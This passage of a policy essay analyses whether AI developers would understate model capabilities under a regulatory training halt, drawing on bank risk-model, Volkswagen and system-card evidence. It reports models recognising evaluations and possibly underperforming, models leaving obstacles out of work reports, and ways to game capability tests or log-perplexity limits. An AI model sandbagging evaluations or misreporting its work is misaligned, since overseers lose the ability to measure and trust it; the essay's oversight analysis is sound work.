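A bank that understates its figure by a tenth has about an even chance of avoiding a penalty, while one honest bank in nine gets one. A bank that understates by a quarter will almost certainly face a penalty, but even the top multiplier only returns its capital to the honest level (4.00 × 0.75 = 3.00), and by then the bank has had up to a year of cheap capital. It also faces closer scrutiny and other compliance costs, which are not included in the table.

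Begley and colleagues treat this delay as central to the bank's choice, because a bank short of capital today may be able to raise it more cheaply later. The break-even formula for AI developers assumed that a developer caught understating keeps none of the value of continuing. Suppose the regulator needs three months to catch a developer during a year-long halt. If V is $6 billion, the developer will have gained $1.5 billion from training by then. A $1.5 billion fine would only take that back, so even certain detection would leave the developer no worse off than if it had told the truth. A regulator would therefore have to finish its checks before granting an exemption, or set a much larger fine.

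Banks probably understated their risk in a way that resembles under-elicitation more than lying. A value-at-risk model needs an estimate of how much markets move, and a bank can base that estimate on a calm period. Begley and colleagues found that reported risk followed past market volatility less closely when a bank was short of capital, which is consistent with banks choosing convenient assumptions. The understatement was also greatest when the financial system was under stress, so the reports were least informative when supervisors needed them most. Capability reports could likewise become least informative as a halt approaches.

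However, exceptions don't prove bad faith. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that large American banks had the most exceptions since 2021 in the quarter when new US tariffs shook the markets, and that JP Morgan had to hold billions more in capital. A developer could also be surprised by what users later get out of its model, so a rule that punished every surprise would punish some developers who had tested carefully.

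### German loans

For ordinary loans, the capital a bank must hold depends on its own estimate of how likely each borrower is to default. German banks moved to this system in stages, so *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares loans under the new system with loans still under the old one. It finds that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

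*The limits of model-based regulation*, a 2014 version of the study, reports that the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, although the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk that the official estimates missed.

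That last comparison would also be useful in AI. A developer sets prices, assigns its engineers' work to models and briefs investors based on what it believes its models can do, so an auditor with access to these records could compare them with the capability report. The method would work best for skills that customers pay for, such as coding.

### Several banks, one borrower

Checking banks' risk estimates against later losses and defaults takes time, and the regulator has to let the risk materialise first. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided both problems by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, known as a syndicate, and each bank estimates the company's probability of default. If two banks give different estimates for the same company at the same time, the difference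 can't be due to the borrower.

An earlier version, Plosser and Santos (2014), *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, uses these estimates, which American supervisors have collected every quarter since 2009. The sample has 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate was from the syndicate's median. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above.

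Banks with less capital reported lower risk. For each percentage point drop in a bank's main capital ratio, its default estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between poorly and well capitalised banks reached about one percentage point. On an average loan, cutting the default estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the required capital by about a sixth.

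The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because less cautious banks both hold less capital and see less risk. It was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for privately held borrowers, where little public information constrains the estimate. Default estimates from banks with little capital also explained the interest rates those banks charged less well, as if the banks set rates using information they left out of their reports.

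This design is the closest parallel to checking one AI developer against another, because it doesn't require a disaster or a long wait. It can also show how much each developer's testing misses, which the regulator needs to know, but doesn't, when it estimates the link between developers' models. The parallel is inexact because banks in a syndicate judge the same borrower, whereas developer A's crossing and developer B's denial concern two different models. To copy the design, a regulator would have to apply every developer's methods to the same model.

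Suppose the regulator's own thorough testing shows that a reference model can complete 80 of 100 dangerous tasks. The regulator then runs the model with the harness, token budget and settings from each developer's latest report. With three developers' methods, the model completes 76, 72 and 70 tasks, but with the fourth's it completes only 40, half of what it can do. If the fourth developer reports 35 successes for its own model, the true number may therefore be nearer 70. The developer could fairly object that it tuned its prompts to its own model and that they suit the reference model badly. The regulator could respond by using several reference models, or by treating a large shortfall as grounds for an audit rather than as proof.

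The regulator should run these tests itself. Developers' staff would know that someone was going to compare their results, so they might try harder than they do in their own company's tests. They might also have a motive to find danger in a rival's model.

The bank studies suggest two more limits. Plosser and Santos stress that their method measures a bank's bias relative to other banks, not the accuracy of its estimates. If all banks understate by the same amount, they are all at the median. In their sample, an average of only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, and with two reports the median is halfway between them, so a single loan can't show which bank is wrong. They also warn that banks that expect such comparisons may report what they think the others will. The developers in the example above might likewise settle on one standard harness that misses half of everyone's successes. A regulator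 could detect this with a reference model it has tested thoroughly, but not by comparing developers only with one another.

Some banks in the sample were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine how much capital they needed. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had a reason to adopt models that would later produce low estimates. Their argument supports the earlier concern about capability records from before a halt becomes law.

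### Volkswagen

American rules limit a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs. In the official test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a driving pattern that every manufacturer knew in advance. Volkswagen's diesels passed, but according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, software in cars from the 2009 model year onwards recognised the test from the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road.

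Researchers found the gap almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. It paid West Virginia University well under $100,000 to measure the emissions of three of them on the road with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which was evidence that a diesel could meet it in ordinary driving.

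The university published its results in May 2014, but Volkswagen didn't admit to the software until September 2015. For over a year it blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. Regulators ended the dispute by refusing to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results. Their refusal resembles a halt with exemptions, in which a developer cannot resume training until it has produced convincing evidence. If the regulators had needed to prove deliberate cheating before acting, they might have waited much longer.

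The penalties were severe. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to an American settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mainly to buy back cars and compensate owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States. The $4.3 billion was about 2% of the group's 2015 revenue, and the two sums together were about 8%. Volkswagen's shares also lost around a third of their value within two days of the news of the cheating. The prospect of such penalties had not deterred the company, even though seven makers of truck engines had settled a similar case with the American government in 1998. The managers responsible presumably thought detection was unlikely, and the cheating did go undetected for about six years.

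A developer could similarly train its model to recognise a standard capability test and fail it, as Alaga and Schuett feared. The West Virginia team succeeded because it tested the cars in real use on public roads, where the software had no reason to detect a test. An AI auditor could disguise its tasks as ordinary work, but it couldn't make a request for help with a pathogen look harmless.

Comparing manufacturers would have worked less well in Europe. In 2014 the same research group reported that the on-road emissions of 15 modern diesel cars from several makers averaged about seven times the European limit. A Volkswagen at several times the limit would not have stood out among them. The European Union responded by adding an on-road test, which became binding for new models in 2017.

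### Where the comparisons break down

In all of these cases, somebody could check the reports against later measurements. The colleges took new samples, the banks recorded losses, and the university tested the cars on the road. A dangerous capability that nobody has elicited leaves no such evidence. The nearest equivalent to a bank's exception is a later discovery that a model can do more than its developer reported, as happened when GPT-4 Turbo was tested with the Naptime harness. A regulator could count such discoveries for each developer, but they depend on skilled outsiders having access to the model. The worst capabilities might be discovered only when they cause the catastrophe that the halt was meant to prevent.

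Repeating a measurement is easier with AI in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same. Pollution changes between visits, so part of the difference between an auditor's reading and a back-check is chance. But capability testers don't yet have standard procedures like those that both the auditors and the back-checkers followed in Gujarat.

The studies also needed many observations. They detected auditors' bias in Gujarat by averaging hundreds of readings, and the banks' bias by averaging over hundreds of quarters or thousands of loans. Five developers and one crossing would be too few to estimate an effect of that size, so an AI regulator would have to examine each developer closely.

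These cases also don't show how common understatement is. Researchers studied Gujarat's audits partly because the audits were already widely distrusted, and Volkswagen's case is well known because the company cheated. Even under the old rules in Gujarat, more than half of the readings really were within the limit, and banks with plenty of capital did not report unusually low risks. The evidence is more useful for understanding when firms understate their numbers than for estimating how many AI developers would.

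Finally, none of these firms faced a halt because of a rival. A plant in Gujarat was judged on its own pollution, and a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates, so these firms had little need to argue that they differed from a competitor. The studies therefore provide a good deal of evidence about underreporting and weak testing but almost none about disputes over comparability. An AI developer could also have much more money at stake, which would strengthen its motive to understate.

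## What AI developers have said about their own models' capabilities

AI developers already rate their models against danger thresholds that they wrote themselves. They publish the ratings in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. When the cards discussed here came out, no law halted anyone's training if a developer declared that its model had crossed a threshold. A candid card from this period is therefore weak evidence of how the same developer would behave if candour cost it billions of dollars. If a card understated capabilities even without that cost, it would be a bad sign for how the developer would report them when a halt was at stake.

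### OpenAI's ratings, from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, defined in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A *High* capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with one. A *Critical* capability brings a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. Training can continue at either level if OpenAI judges its safeguards good enough.

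| Date | Model | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the level |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI's finding |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, High in AI self-improvement | OpenAI's finding |

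The first two ratings went beyond what OpenAI had shown. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Declaring every threshold that can't be ruled out weakens the incentive to test carelessly, because a developer that tests less can rule out less. In the first section's example, when careless testers reported that the model was below the threshold, there was still a 41% chance that it was above. A developer following this practice would have to declare that threshold reached. But when OpenAI adopted the practice, a declaration required extra safeguards, whereas under a scale-wide halt it could stop OpenAI's training and every other developer's.

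The declarations had a downside for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company tightened its default restrictions on risky cyber requests. OpenAI admits that this blocks some legitimate research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. But customers also learn from a Critical rating that a model is very good at finding flaws, so announcing one isn't wholly against the company's interest.

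OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also contains unflattering results. The two models it covers, Astra and the lighter Sol, more often leave obstacles out of reports on their work. In early tests, they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI also published its log-perplexity figures that month. Together, these publications suggest that the company discloses a good deal when it has fairly little to lose by doing so.

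### Where outside testers disagree with OpenAI

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, compares OpenAI's results with those of outside testers. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the biological results point in several directions:

- OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline at the High level and a small net gain at the Critical level.
- Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements.
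- SecureBio, another outside tester, found some improvements and some declines.
- Two leading experts found the model weak at devising threats.

Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. OpenAI reports that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. A simpler explanation is that the testers measured different skills. The disagreement had little effect in November because OpenAI had already rated the model High. If a halt had depended on the Critical level, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to prefer its own result to Sequitur's.

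In cybersecurity, OpenAI's tests showed more progress than those of the security company Irregular. In OpenAI's tests, Astra exploited recently disclosed browser flaws to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in its own evaluation, although Astra discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. AISI placed Astra at the frontier.

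OpenAI got higher results than one outsider did for a skill that customers buy, and lower results than another did for a skill that few customers want. This is the pattern we would expect if the earlier argument about commercial incentives is right. But it comes from one model and a few tests of differing difficulty, so chance or test design could easily have produced it.

The rating for AI self-improvement involved more judgment. OpenAI used five tests, including diagnosing failed research experiments, writing faster programs for its chips and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. It rated Astra, but not Sol, as High, although the two models score similarly on OpenAI's general capability index. They differ more clearly on other tests. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests are good enough only when combined with experience of using the models internally, which a regulator would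 not have.

### Anthropic's thresholds without numbers

Anthropic's July 2026 card for its model Opus 5 defines two levels of biological and chemical risk. *CB-1* covers capabilities relating to the synthesis of known weapons, and *CB-2* covers those relating to novel weapons. The company put Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave the same rating to Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

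The evidence behind the November rating shows how much discretion this leaves. In one exercise, participants worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on a difficult scientific scenario. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. In one about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so.
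- No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Anthropic found that the model was strong at reviewing literature but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have reached it. He asks the same about cybersecurity, where Anthropic says its second tier requires a model to carry out entire operations on its own. Mythos 5.2 has nearly reached the maximum score on one of the company's cyber tests. On another, which includes some unsolvable tasks, it solved 341 of 869.

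The estimate of working days saved rose by almost 80% between the September and November cards. If it rises by as much again, Anthropic can again say that the model has improved but hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic may be right each time, but if a threshold has no number, a developer can cross it in small steps without ever making a false statement. Karnofsky noticed the same vagueness in the companies' early frameworks. A regulator running a halt would need to decide which result counts as crossing the threshold before it saw any scores.

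### A quarter of the research, but not twice the speed

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for AI research if using it inside the company makes research and development progress twice as fast. In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling. The same month, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

These two statements sound as if they conflict, but arithmetic shows that they needn't. Suppose a share *s* of the work takes 1/*k* of the time it used to, and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed is then

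1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With *s* at 0.26, even an infinitely fast Claude would raise the overall speed to only 1/0.74, or 1.35 times the old speed. The result is the same if people do as much work as before and Claude's added work makes up 26% of the new total. Even with Claude infinitely fast, doubling the overall speed would require the 74% of the work that people lead to go about 1.5 times as fast.

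That is quite possible, because people also use Claude in the work they lead. A METR note argues that Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly above twofold. However, a researcher's speed is different from the company's progress, since faster researchers may still have to wait for computing time. The 26% figure therefore neither proves nor disproves a doubling.

In its 1 September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model's effect on internal research was in line with current trends and that outside tests by METR were consistent with this. In the same card, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

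### A threshold not triggered on Monday and met on Tuesday

The November card's best estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The factor was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits of the statistical model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold.

The 32 fits in 100 can be read loosely as a probability of about 0.32 that the true figure was at least 2. At that probability, the regulator in the earlier examples would have refused an exemption even under its more lenient standard of 0.3. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" practice would also have led to a declaration. Anthropic instead asked whether its best estimate was above the line. Both choices are defensible, but a developer free to choose between the two standards during a halt would almost always prefer Anthropic's.

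Mowshowitz thinks the decision was wrong and calls the card's list of limitations "motivated grasping at straws". He cites a METR report from a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model than the one the card covers, but Mowshowitz thinks the two have fairly similar capabilities.

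Anthropic can reasonably argue that its threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, and that progress can speed up for other reasons. Mowshowitz himself allows, in his review of GPT-6.2, that part of the change in Anthropic's trend may come from the company catching up with OpenAI in resources and changing its focus.

The day after the release, Anthropic amended its *S-1*, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In the amendment, it said that it had met the threshold after all, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes *or expects* the specified acceleration, so the card and the filing are compatible. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a milder account from TechCrunch, that the company might soon reach the threshold and had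 not designated any current model.

The company said in the card that the new model hadn't triggered the threshold, but said in its share prospectus that the company had met it. Companies face legal liability for misleading investors, which may explain why the more alarming statement appeared in the prospectus. A regulator could use the same pressure by requiring executives to sign capability reports under similar penalties.

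Mowshowitz goes further and finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay under the limit. His evidence is that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This is weak evidence of intent, because developers change models before release for many reasons, including safety and cost. But a rule that judges only released models could miss the internal version, which is the one that matters for a halt on training, because a developer could keep a stronger version for its own research and submit a weaker one for testing.

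METR considered the early version a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate research at Anthropic. Some of the supporting evidence came from Anthropic, such as the claim that the model solves most of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz suspects that METR could run few tests of its own. AISI and a company called Frontier Design also tested the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic reported that the model suspected it was under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

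### What customers, investors and lawmakers hear

Anthropic's announcement for customers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), emphasizes the model's best results, including software migrations that engineers couldn't otherwise have completed, three working electronic devices that it designed from scratch, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem finished in 30 hours. The biological section of the system card for the same model instead emphasizes its lapses of judgment. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model can be excellent where it can check its work and still be poor at judging which biological idea is new.

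The difference would still be useful to an auditor. If a developer tells customers that a model finished a month of engineering work in a day, the auditor can ask for the harness and token budget used to get that result and use them in the capability test.

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October, before its listing in November. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages and include the possibility that models develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

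Statements like these are weak evidence of what a developer expects. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of. A warning that something may happen protects the company whether or not its managers expect it. A statement about the past is stronger evidence. Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that it had sometimes failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. This supports the sceptical view of its system cards, since even an honest developer could be months late in declaring that a research threshold had been crossed.

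Despite the filing's long list of risks, Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. In his reading, the core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with that plan has a motive to tell investors that it is close to closing the loop and to tell regulators that it hasn't done so yet. Anthropic made the first claim in its amended filing and the second in the system card, and both had a factual basis.

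Critics also see a difference between what Anthropic tells the public and what it tells lawmakers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, praised Amodei's November essay but said the company should be judged on its actions. According to Common Dreams, he noted that its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and mostly limit the government to blocking models that pose imminent catastrophic harm. Almost no capability finding would justify blocking a model under such a rule. Amodei has since promised to make advocacy for his five principles a top priority, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws.

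### Criticism of the evidence behind the ratings

In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

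Much of the other evidence was not public. METR notes that Anthropic's case depended substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the full survey. METR had seen some of this through other work with the company, but most readers could not check it.

A weak survey can overstate a model's effect. In a discussion started by wunan on the LessWrong forum, a critic of an Anthropic system card noted that heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of 2x and an average above 3x. The critic complained that the company offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration, but also suspected that staff had exaggerated. A METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. If Anthropic had taken the survey at face value, it might have declared too early that the model had reached the threshold.

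Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revisions to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and to the rules on what the company redacts. The revisions relate to subjects METR had raised, although METR objected mainly to the evidence. The November card was better on this point because it gave an estimate with a margin of error that outsiders could dispute.

The revisions also show that a developer can change its own thresholds. There are good reasons to do so, because early definitions were vague and experience makes them clearer. But a developer that rewrites a threshold already knows roughly how its current models score. A legal halt would have to stop developers from changing the thresholds that trigger it, or they could raise a threshold instead of reporting lower capability.

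Anthropic and OpenAI also attract criticism because they publish enough for others to criticise. In December 2025, METR found that only seven of twelve companies' safety policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not. Mowshowitz says that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally from Google, often reveal things that embarrass the companies. He worries that xAI or Meta could game a legal requirement to produce such reports, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could too if they chose. Evidence from the most forthcoming developers probably makes the industry look more candid than it is.

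### One framework for the law and another for real?

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and also keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will make "one submission for the law" and a separate, real one if necessary.

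The existence of two documents doesn't by itself show that Anthropic applies a lower standard in one of them. In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz argues that both documents require Anthropic to treat the model as having reached the research threshold. If he is right, the documents don't differ on the threshold he thinks Anthropic evaded, and his complaint there is about how the company applied it.

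The incentive he suspects is real. A developer that fails to comply with its legal framework breaks the law, so it has reason to promise less in that framework than in a voluntary policy. This would be a serious problem for a halt, because if the legal document used looser definitions or required less testing, a developer could honestly report to the regulator that a model was below a threshold while its own staff treated the model as above it. A regulator could guard against this by asking for every internal rating of a model, whichever policy the rating was made under.

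### Clauses that refer to rivals

Both companies have rules that take account of what their competitors do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere.

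Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. Under Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in force since February 2026, it promises to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will pace its development only if the whole industry does. The company will still take some steps alone, such as admitting embedded evaluators, and Amodei says it delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

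OpenAI's clause relaxes a developer's duties when a rival has a dangerous model, but a scale-wide halt requires the developer to stop training because of that same model. The developer's interest in how its own model compares with the rival's therefore changes under a halt.

| Rule | What the rival does | Effect on the developer | What the developer gains by arguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause | Builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may loosen its own safeguards | The rival's model really is dangerous |
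| Anthropic's policy | Stays close behind or pulls ahead | It need not pause | The rival's models are about as capable as its own |
| Scale-wide halt with exemptions | Crosses the threshold | It must stop unless exempt | The rival's result is no evidence about its own model |

To apply either company's rule, a developer has to investigate its rivals and judge how capable they are. Anthropic, for example, can't decide whether it has a significant lead without comparing its models with other developers'. If it later sought an exemption by claiming that such a comparison was impossible, a regulator could ask to see the one it had already made.

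## Disputes over whether models from different developers can be compared

Companies compare models privately, each by its own method. A regulator judging a claim that two models are too different to compare would want one measure that works for every developer. OpenAI proposed a candidate, *log-perplexity*, in Jakub Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.

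### One number for every developer

A language model reads text as a series of tokens and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. For a test text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the token that came second, and so on. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of L means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of e^(−L).

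| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New "transformative capabilities" that he can't yet name |

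Pachocki wants developers to agree on a common limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. None of them would go past it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

The measure would appeal to a regulator that expects developers to understate their models' capabilities. Testers apply it to the base model, the product of pretraining, so the score doesn't depend on a harness, a token budget or clever prompts, and a developer has few ways to under-elicit. It also captures gains in training efficiency, which a compute threshold misses. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, made that point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, though he wasn't sure that perplexity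 is exactly the right metric. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

If every developer had a comparable score, a regulator could judge developer B by its own score and rely less on developer A having crossed a threshold. But OpenAI also wants shared standards to accommodate different technical approaches and accepts that interpreting them will take some judgment, both of which would help a developer trying to escape a halt.

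### Different texts and different tokens

Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which is the first weakness Pachocki lists. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI took its values from a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of training. A rival's model has had less chance to learn OpenAI's coding habits, so it might predict the code less well than an equally capable OpenAI model would. Pachocki also says that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

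A developer can also make its model look weaker through the choice of test text. Code often contains random strings, such as security keys. No model can do better than a 1 in 16 guess at a random hexadecimal digit, so the expected loss on each one is at least ln 16, or about 2.77. If one token in fifty were such a digit, a model with a loss of 0.70 on the rest of the text would have an overall loss of about 0.74. A developer that picked its own test data could therefore stay above a limit of 0.70 without changing its model.

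*Tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause another problem. Suppose A's tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and B's averages 4.5. On the same text, A's model scores 0.80 and B's scores 0.90. B's looks weaker, but dividing by the length of the tokens shows that the two predict the text equally well:

- A: 0.80 / 4 = 0.20 per byte
- B: 0.90 / 4.5 = 0.20 per byte

B's tokens are longer, so each is harder to predict, but the same text contains fewer of them. Under a limit of 0.85 per token, A would have to stop while B could continue. A could fairly object that the scores aren't comparable. If B had also scored 0.80, its model would have been better, at 0.18 per byte, and B would have had no reason to raise the difference in tokenizers.

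Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supported OpenAI's initiative and, in the post that Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the numbers "directly comparable" because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer. He suggested that other companies report bits per byte, which makes the same correction as the example above, and use different test data, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case. PYMNTS summarises him as saying that companies' scores are not directly comparable, but omits his exception for Microsoft.

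Comparisons between one company's models can also go wrong. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Results from a small test depend more on chance. If the error on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, a test of 10,000 tokens would have a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, which is more than the width of Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window. Testing both models on the same text would cancel much of that error, which is another reason to insist on a shared test.

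Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, and said that even scores that can't be compared across companies would show how fast each company is progressing. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a concrete alternative metric. He also thinks the law may be keeping Anthropic from publishing. After its share listing, Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December, and publishing its score could lead investors to ask why it wasn't in the S-1. Because Anthropic's silence may have this innocent explanation, a regulator can't infer much from it, as in Dye's theory.

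### What the number leaves out

Pachocki says that reasoning in writing before answering drastically increases a model's capabilities but doesn't lower its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A limit based on log-perplexity alone would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as about equally dangerous.

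A developer with a mediocre base model and excellent later training could therefore stay within such a limit, report its score accurately and still have a more dangerous model than a rival that had to stop. A developer with an excellent base model could argue that its low score exaggerated the danger because it hadn't yet trained the model to reason. That might be true, but it would be a poor reason for an exemption, which would let the developer do that training.

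The score also has no direct link to any task. Pachocki argues for watching it because new abilities have appeared as it fell, but he concedes that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which values. Mowshowitz accepts his account of the sudden progress in mathematics at about 0.76 but doubts that it proves the lower score was the cause, because everything about the models was improving at once. The evidence comes from a few models, all from one company. If A's model crossed a biological threshold at 0.76, B could reasonably say that its own model at 0.76 was trained on data that excluded papers on pathogens. B could also make this claim falsely, and the model's log-perplexity on a codebase would not help a regulator check it.

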